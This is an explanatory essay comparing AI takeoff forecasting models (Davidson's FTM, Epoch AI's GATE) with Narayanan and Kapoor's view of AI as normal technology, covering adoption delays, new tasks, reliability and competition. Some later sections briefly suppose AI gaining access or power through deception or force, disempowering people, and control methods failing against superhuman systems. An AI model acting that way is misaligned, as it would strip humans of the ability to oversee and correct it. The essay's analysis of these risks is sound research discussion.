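The delay run comes closest to the slow-diffusion view, but it needs an equation that neither takeoff model contains. Narayanan and Kapoor make several other claims that a user can't enter as a setting. A modeller could represent some of them by adding a variable, often one economists already use. Others challenge the quantities the models start from, such as a single scale of ability.

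### Claims that need another variable

Even the adoption delay can be more complex than a fixed number of years. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in which organisations first invest in new processes and skills that official statistics mostly miss, and the measured gains come later. GATE includes chips, ordinary capital and research, but not this organisational capital.

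Neither model includes new work for people. The FTM weights tasks by their value in 2020, and *GATE* describes its set of tasks as static. Davidson concedes in a footnote that the economy's tasks are not fixed and that AI will help create new ones. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that one kind of new work, controlling AI, will take up a growing part of people's jobs.

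Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published a model with new tasks in 2018. In it, machines take over older tasks while new ones appear in which people have the advantage. A simpler version, constructed for this reference, shows what this could add to a takeoff model. Suppose AI takes over a fraction h of people's tasks each year, and new tasks, which people do at first, increase the total number by a fraction n. Then:

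long-run adopted share = h ÷ (h + n)

If h is 5%, AI ends up doing 83% of tasks when n is 1% and 71% when n is 2%. People keep a lasting share of the work even if AI could eventually learn any particular task. The result depends on how long people keep each new task, which averages 20 years when h is 5%. The Asterisk article says that strong AGI would by definition be "better than humans at shifting to new tasks". If AI took over new tasks after an average of one year, people would keep only about 1% of the work.

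A model needs more than one kind of task to represent regulation that differs by occupation. In Acemoglu and Lensman's (2024) multi-sector model, gradual adoption can be best for society because the harms are uncertain and companies don't bear all of them. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can make slower adoption optimal. In the chasing equation, τ would then rise as AI improved. However, this result concerns what regulators should do, and real regulators may act sooner or later.

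Both takeoff models also omit reliability, because they assume AI either can or can't do a task. But many jobs consist of long sequences of steps in which one error spoils the result. Kremer's O-ring theory models this by multiplying the chances of success at each step. AI that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time completes the whole sequence without error only 37% of the time. To complete it 99% of the time, AI would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time. All five forecasters in the Asterisk article accept that AI can do well on average and still fail far worse than any person would.

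If more effective compute makes AI more reliable, a user can represent this by raising the training requirement or widening the gap, without adding a variable. But if AI becomes reliable only through experience in the field, more compute won't be enough. *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have taken about 20 years of development and field trials. Davidson lists data and training environments among the inputs that the FTM leaves out. He suggests a fuller framework might include a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with either more computation or better data.

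Economists have modelled learning from production at least since Kenneth Arrow's work on "learning by doing" in 1962. A modeller could add it to the chasing equation by assuming that AI's ability can exceed its use by no more than a margin, g:

f = the smaller of (the share that compute allows) and (a + g)

In the earlier example, compute alone would let AI do everything after five years, and τ is 20. If g is 30 percentage points, lack of experience becomes the limit after about a year, and the adopted share then rises by only 1.5 points a year. AI can do half of all tasks around year 10, is actually doing half of them around year 30, and can do all of them around year 44.

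This run meets the adoption target with a τ of 20, which the history of electric motors supports much better than a τ of 60. If the run started now, AI would be able to do everything by about 2070. That is not far from Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that people will stay ahead in many jobs for 50 years. The run still misses the growth target at GATE's default ρ. AI adds about 2.6% a year to output at first and about 5% by the time it does half of all tasks. Nobody has measured g either, and the 30 points are only an illustration.

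Competition between firms is the hardest of these omissions to assess, because it could speed up or slow down AI's effects. Epoch AI gave GATE a single planner to avoid what *GATE* calls "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition in legal services and scientific research turns gains from AI into arms races with little value to society.

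The Tullock contest, a standard model in economics, shows how AI could increase the amount of legal work without changing either side's chance of winning. Suppose two companies are fighting over $1 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work on the case. Each does best by spending $250,000. If AI cuts the cost of legal work by 90%, each company still spends $250,000 and gets ten times as much work, but its chance of winning stays at 50%. In GATE, the extra legal work would count as extra output.

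However, competition can also push firms to adopt AI sooner. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* predicts that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will speed up diffusion. Adding competition to a takeoff model therefore wouldn't necessarily support the slow-diffusion forecast.

### One scale, and a list that ends

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay also argues against ranking AI and people by intelligence. They write that human intelligence "cannot be coherently placed on a spectrum of intelligence", because people use tools and can absorb other intelligences, including AI, into their own. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argues that this "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity".

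GATE's equation 13 turns one number, effective compute, into the share of tasks that AI can do. This requires only a ranking of tasks by how much compute they need, not a ranking of minds. Davidson notes that his milestones could refer to many narrow AIs working together, and he thinks his model fits that reading better than it fits one general system. He illustrates the idea with Hans Moravec's picture of a landscape of human abilities that AI gradually floods. The picture has a single water level, but using it doesn't require deciding whether a chess player is more intelligent than a driver.

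Another weakness of using a single scale is that effective compute reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension, as *GATE* acknowledges. Suppose a new algorithm is 100 times as efficient for mathematics and programming but no better for nursing or negotiation. GATE would add two OOMs to effective compute for every task, which raises the automatable share by about 30 percentage points on the default settings. If the algorithm helps with only half of the tasks at each level of difficulty, the true rise is about 15 points. A modeller could fix this by giving each kind of task its own efficiency, but would then have to estimate many more numbers.

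Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the current paradigm are harder to represent. The FTM is built on the assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AI for all cognitive tasks using the ideas available in 2020. Someone who thinks that no amount would have been enough has no value to enter. A requirement of 10^60 FLOP would keep AI from automating most work for a very long time, but it would leave out the possibility that a new idea suddenly makes the work feasible. Representing that possibility would require a variable for when new paradigms arrive.

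In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the guide, they explain that good forecasters may already be close to the lowest error that the available data allow, and that people will improve as their tools do. GATE can't express either explanation, because it has no such limit on the quality of work and people in the model don't get better at a task by using AI.

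A limit on how well AI can forecast wouldn't necessarily keep forecasters employed, because a company has good reason to use AI that matches them at a tenth of the price. The hypothesis matters more for safety than for jobs, because AI that can't out-argue people has a harder time manipulating them.

Both takeoff models also assume a finite list of tasks, 100% of which AI can eventually do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep controlling AI systems and deciding how organisations should use them. A person's role in these tasks may depend on rights and responsibilities, and more training wouldn't give an AI system the authority to sign off its own work. A GATE user could cap automation at 95% to leave room for human control, but the program would treat the cap as a limit on AI's abilities.

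Human control could also continue through an enormous economic transformation, so it doesn't guarantee normal growth. If people keep 5% of tasks forever and can move between them, the bottleneck formula allows output to reach about 140 times its original level at GATE's default ρ and about 36 times at a ρ of −1.2. People's share of the work is therefore a poor guide to how fast the economy changes.

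### Capability, power and what society does with them

Takeoff models have made many readers think about human extinction, but neither model has a variable for power. Davidson believes that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, there will very likely be AI that could permanently disempower humanity "if it wanted to". This is his interpretation of a model run, and someone can accept every equation in the FTM and still reject that interpretation.

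Narayanan and Kapoor do reject it, writing in their essay that "intelligence is not the property at stake" and that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* finds the central disagreement in a diagram from the essay that contrasts two causal chains from greater capability to loss of control. On the superintelligence view, a more capable AI is more or less inevitably more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think its power depends on the institutions around it.

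Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that the two should be kept apart. If intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived, but his power came largely from his position in a state. This example doesn't settle whether an AI system could gain such a position without anyone's permission.

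A modeller could make AI's power depend on the adopted share, so that AI has only the access organisations give it, or on the automatable share, so that AI could gain access by deception or force. The choice affects diffusion too. Davidson suggests that AI well above human level might remove deployment delays by disempowering people. In the chasing equation, τ would then fall almost to zero, for a reason with no counterpart in the history of electricity.

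Narayanan and Kapoor also reject technological determinism, particularly the idea that AI will act to shape its own future. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi take a related position in *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They think treating large models as early forms of self-motivated agents is a category error, and they expect AI to matter in ways quite different from those described in inherited stories about it.

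Takeoff models are mathematically deterministic, in that the same inputs normally give the same path. That alone doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because a user who simulates a cap on training is treating the future as something people can change. But the people in the models hardly respond to events. GATE's planner responds to returns on investment, while the model has no legislature that reacts to an accident and no profession that changes its rules. A modeler could add a rule for such reactions, but would have to know in advance how societies react.

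There is some evidence that predicting AI's social effects is difficult. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* mentions a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One scenario can't show that social effects are unpredictable in general, but it suggests that getting the automatable share right wouldn't be enough to get the rest of a forecast right.

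*AI as Normal Technology* also makes a recommendation. It describes its view as "as much a prescription as a prediction", and no model setting can express the claim that people ought to keep control of AI. A model can estimate what happens if they do, but its measure of success may leave out what people care about. GATE's planner values only consumption, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* argues that consumption, total utility and survival leave much of what makes a good life unspecified.

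*AI is Not Normal Technology* says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It rejects their framework because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Its author could accept every number in the delay run as a forecast and still judge "normal" to be the wrong word.

### Does a missing parameter show a different structure?

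It is tempting to argue from these omissions to a structural disagreement:

1. If a model's settings can express both views, the two camps differ only over numbers.
2. The settings of the FTM and GATE can't express some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims.
3. Therefore, the camps differ over structure.

This argument is invalid. Its first premise covers only cases where the settings can express both views, so it implies nothing about cases where they can't. To reach the conclusion, the argument would also need the premise that if the camps differ only over numbers, the existing models can express both views. That is a much stronger claim, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

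A modeller can turn almost any structural difference into a parameter by building a larger model. Each of the additions described above has a value that brings back the original takeoff model:

| Claim | New parameter | Value that restores the takeoff model |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks for people | Yearly growth in the number of tasks that people do first | Zero |
| Regulation by occupation | Extra adoption delay in each occupation | Zero everywhere |
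| Reliability | Number of steps in which one error spoils the result | One |
| Learning from real-world use | Margin by which ability can exceed use | 100 percentage points |
| Wasteful competition | Share of work that only helps one side beat another | Zero |

On this reasoning, Davidson and Narayanan could both use the larger model, and Davidson would just enter zero more often.

This objection proves too much, because the same method would work on any two forecasts. A model could multiply one by a weight w and the other by 1 − w, then add them together, and two people who disagree about everything would disagree only about w. But nobody could measure w without waiting to see which forecast came true. The margin g is more useful because researchers could, in principle, train AI with and without records from real workplaces and compare how well it does there. Expressing a dispute as a parameter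 is useful only if the parameter stands for something that both sides recognise and could investigate.

Modellers also leave things out for convenience, so omitting something from a model doesn't mean they deny it exists. Epoch AI omits technical progress outside AI partly to keep GATE simple enough to solve, and *GATE* lists new tasks among the ways its assumptions could be wrong. Davidson acknowledges the missing lags in the FTM.

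What a modeller leaves out often shows what the modeller considers secondary, but that isn't enough to support the argument. Davidson's allowance for missing frictions makes takeoff only about 30% longer. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably find this far too small, and they care mainly about use, which the adjustment doesn't measure. On capabilities, though, both sides believe that frictions cause delay and disagree about how much.

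The argument that a missing parameter shows a structural disagreement also fails because it applies to fast-takeoff forecasts too, and would mean that Davidson structurally disagrees with his own model. He says that his framework can't predict "AI kills us all if it's not aligned", or whether AI will be superhuman at deception. These possibilities matter greatly to many people who expect a fast takeoff.

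Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, is an even clearer case. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports his main expectation as 5% annual growth until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". His forecast stays within the 5% growth ceiling until those last seconds, so a growth model could match it year by year without including anything he thinks is important.

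By Davidson's reasoning, slow diffusion could also make such a sudden change more likely. Because of deployment lags, he expects much less time than the FTM predicts between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI becoming able to kill everyone. The danger could plausibly even come before the economic gain. Decades of slow adoption therefore wouldn't imply that the risks will develop slowly too.

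Economists can add this danger to a growth model. Jones (2024), for example, analyses the trade-off between faster growth from AI and existential risk. Adding a chance of catastrophe would make the FTM more complete, but it wouldn't show whether Davidson and Narayanan disagree about how likely a catastrophe is or what could cause one.

A disagreement is structural only if the two camps hold incompatible views about how things are linked. The dispute over power comes close. Many people on the fast side think that enough capability would let AI take power without permission, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system and don't disappear when its design improves. This dispute is better evidence of a structural disagreement than the FTM's lack of a deception variable, which neither camp would defend as a claim about the world.

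### The case against a middle ground

Narayanan and Kapoor think the two positions are coherent worldviews with "very different causal understandings" of how technology affects society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn that mixing parts of both may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For the same reason, they think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong".

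Narayanan and Kapoor's exchange with Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, supports this. Alexander considers recursive self-improvement a crux and was surprised that their essay barely mentioned it, but it matters much less to them because they expect external bottlenecks. On forecasting and persuasion, Alexander points out that evolution had no reason to give people the best possible forecasting ability. They answer that they never meant a biological limit, since human ability includes people's tools. The two sides disagree here about what to compare AI with, so a better estimate of human performance wouldn't help until they agreed whether to count those tools.

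But mixed positions aren't always inconsistent. The model with two delays has a consistent solution in which AI companies automate their research within eight years while the rest of the economy takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this scenario implausible because they think developers need feedback from real use to build strong AGI. That is an additional causal claim, and someone who doubts it can consistently hold the mixed position.

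The guide says that the arguments about the economy and those about safety overlap little, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. Someone could therefore expect slow economic change and still think that controlling advanced AI will be very hard. That is a kind of middle ground, though perhaps not the kind that people asking for a compromise on dates have in mind.

Their warning makes more sense as a claim about which values go together. People who think AI needs real-world experience will usually also expect slow self-improvement, long delays and limited power for AI, while those who think laboratories can do without that experience will tend to expect the opposite. Davidson linked inputs in his simulations for similar reasons. Such links could make two distant forecasts more likely than anything between them without making the middle impossible.

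Narayanan and Kapoor also call their thesis almost a tautology. They argue that a long causal chain connects capability to social impact, that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that anyone who shares this understanding accepts the thesis. But a process with many steps isn't necessarily slow. Davidson could agree that development, deployment and impact are separate steps and still expect the whole process to take ten years. To support a forecast of decades, Narayanan and Kapoor need stronger claims about how long each step takes and whether AI can shorten it.

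*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, puts the dividing line elsewhere. It calls the team's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The team expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, producing models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI can't do no longer matter. The two-to-ten-year range is a number, but the idea that self-improvement can get past those limits is a claim about cause and effect.

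In the Asterisk article, the same authors agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, though they add that it may stop being one somewhat earlier if the transition is long. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. So both sides could accept a model in which adoption follows slow rules until strong AGI arrives and much faster rules afterwards.

In the worked example, the speed of adoption depends heavily on whether the rules change. With a constant τ of 20 years, AI does half of all tasks in year 15 and 90% in year 47. If τ instead drops to one year when AI becomes able to do everything, in year 5, AI does half of all tasks by the middle of the following year and 90% just after year 7. The two runs are identical for the first five years, so even if the slow rules matched adoption well before strong AGI, that would be poor evidence about what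 happens afterward.

The two camps would still disagree about how AI can reach that point. *AI 2027* argues that companies can get there by automating their own research, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can do it alone. Their framework is compatible with a more gradual route, but they consider its endpoint too distant to plan for.

### A test both camps could use

A better way to tell a structural disagreement from a numerical one is to ask whether both camps would accept the same enlarged model and argue only over its values. They would have to agree that every quantity in the model refers to something real, and that each side's forecast would follow if that side's values were correct. It wouldn't matter which equations either camp had left out of an earlier model.

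Researchers could build much of such a model from existing parts. According to *GATE*, its account of how investment becomes effective compute can stand alone and is easy to embed in models that make different assumptions about automation and the economy. A modeller could keep that part and add learning from use, new tasks, adoption delays and abilities that differ by occupation.

The gap between benchmarks and useful work would probably pass the test. In the Asterisk article, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the gap is important but disagree about its size. Someone could measure it by giving AI the same kind of task first as a benchmark and then in a real organisation.

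Learning from real-world use might also be expressible as a setting, though Narayanan and Kapoor would first have to accept a measure of AI's ability. They doubt that anyone would necessarily know that AGI had been built, even afterwards. However, the guide describes their plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for evaluating AI agents, into an early warning system. It would show when agents had crossed capability thresholds for transformative effects in particular domains. They think crossing a threshold is necessary for those effects but not always sufficient. Such thresholds are close to an automatable share for each occupation, with a separate adoption delay. The plan suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor object less to measuring ability than to reducing it to one number.

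The link from capability to power currently fails the test. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so they probably wouldn't accept a model that includes it as a variable. They also think people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making AI act according to human values and expectations. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree for weaker AI but expect control without alignment to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. A modeller could replace "superintelligence" with the chance that a given method of control fails against a given system. Both camps could discuss that chance, and researchers could test it on existing AI. The camps would still have to agree on how to extend the results to future systems.

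Some disagreements would remain even if both camps accepted the model and all its parameter settings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. It calls for work that distinguishes disagreements about facts, about theories and about values. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with the *AI 2027* forecasters on the chance that human control would fail, but disagree with them about how much economic benefit people should give up to reduce that chance.
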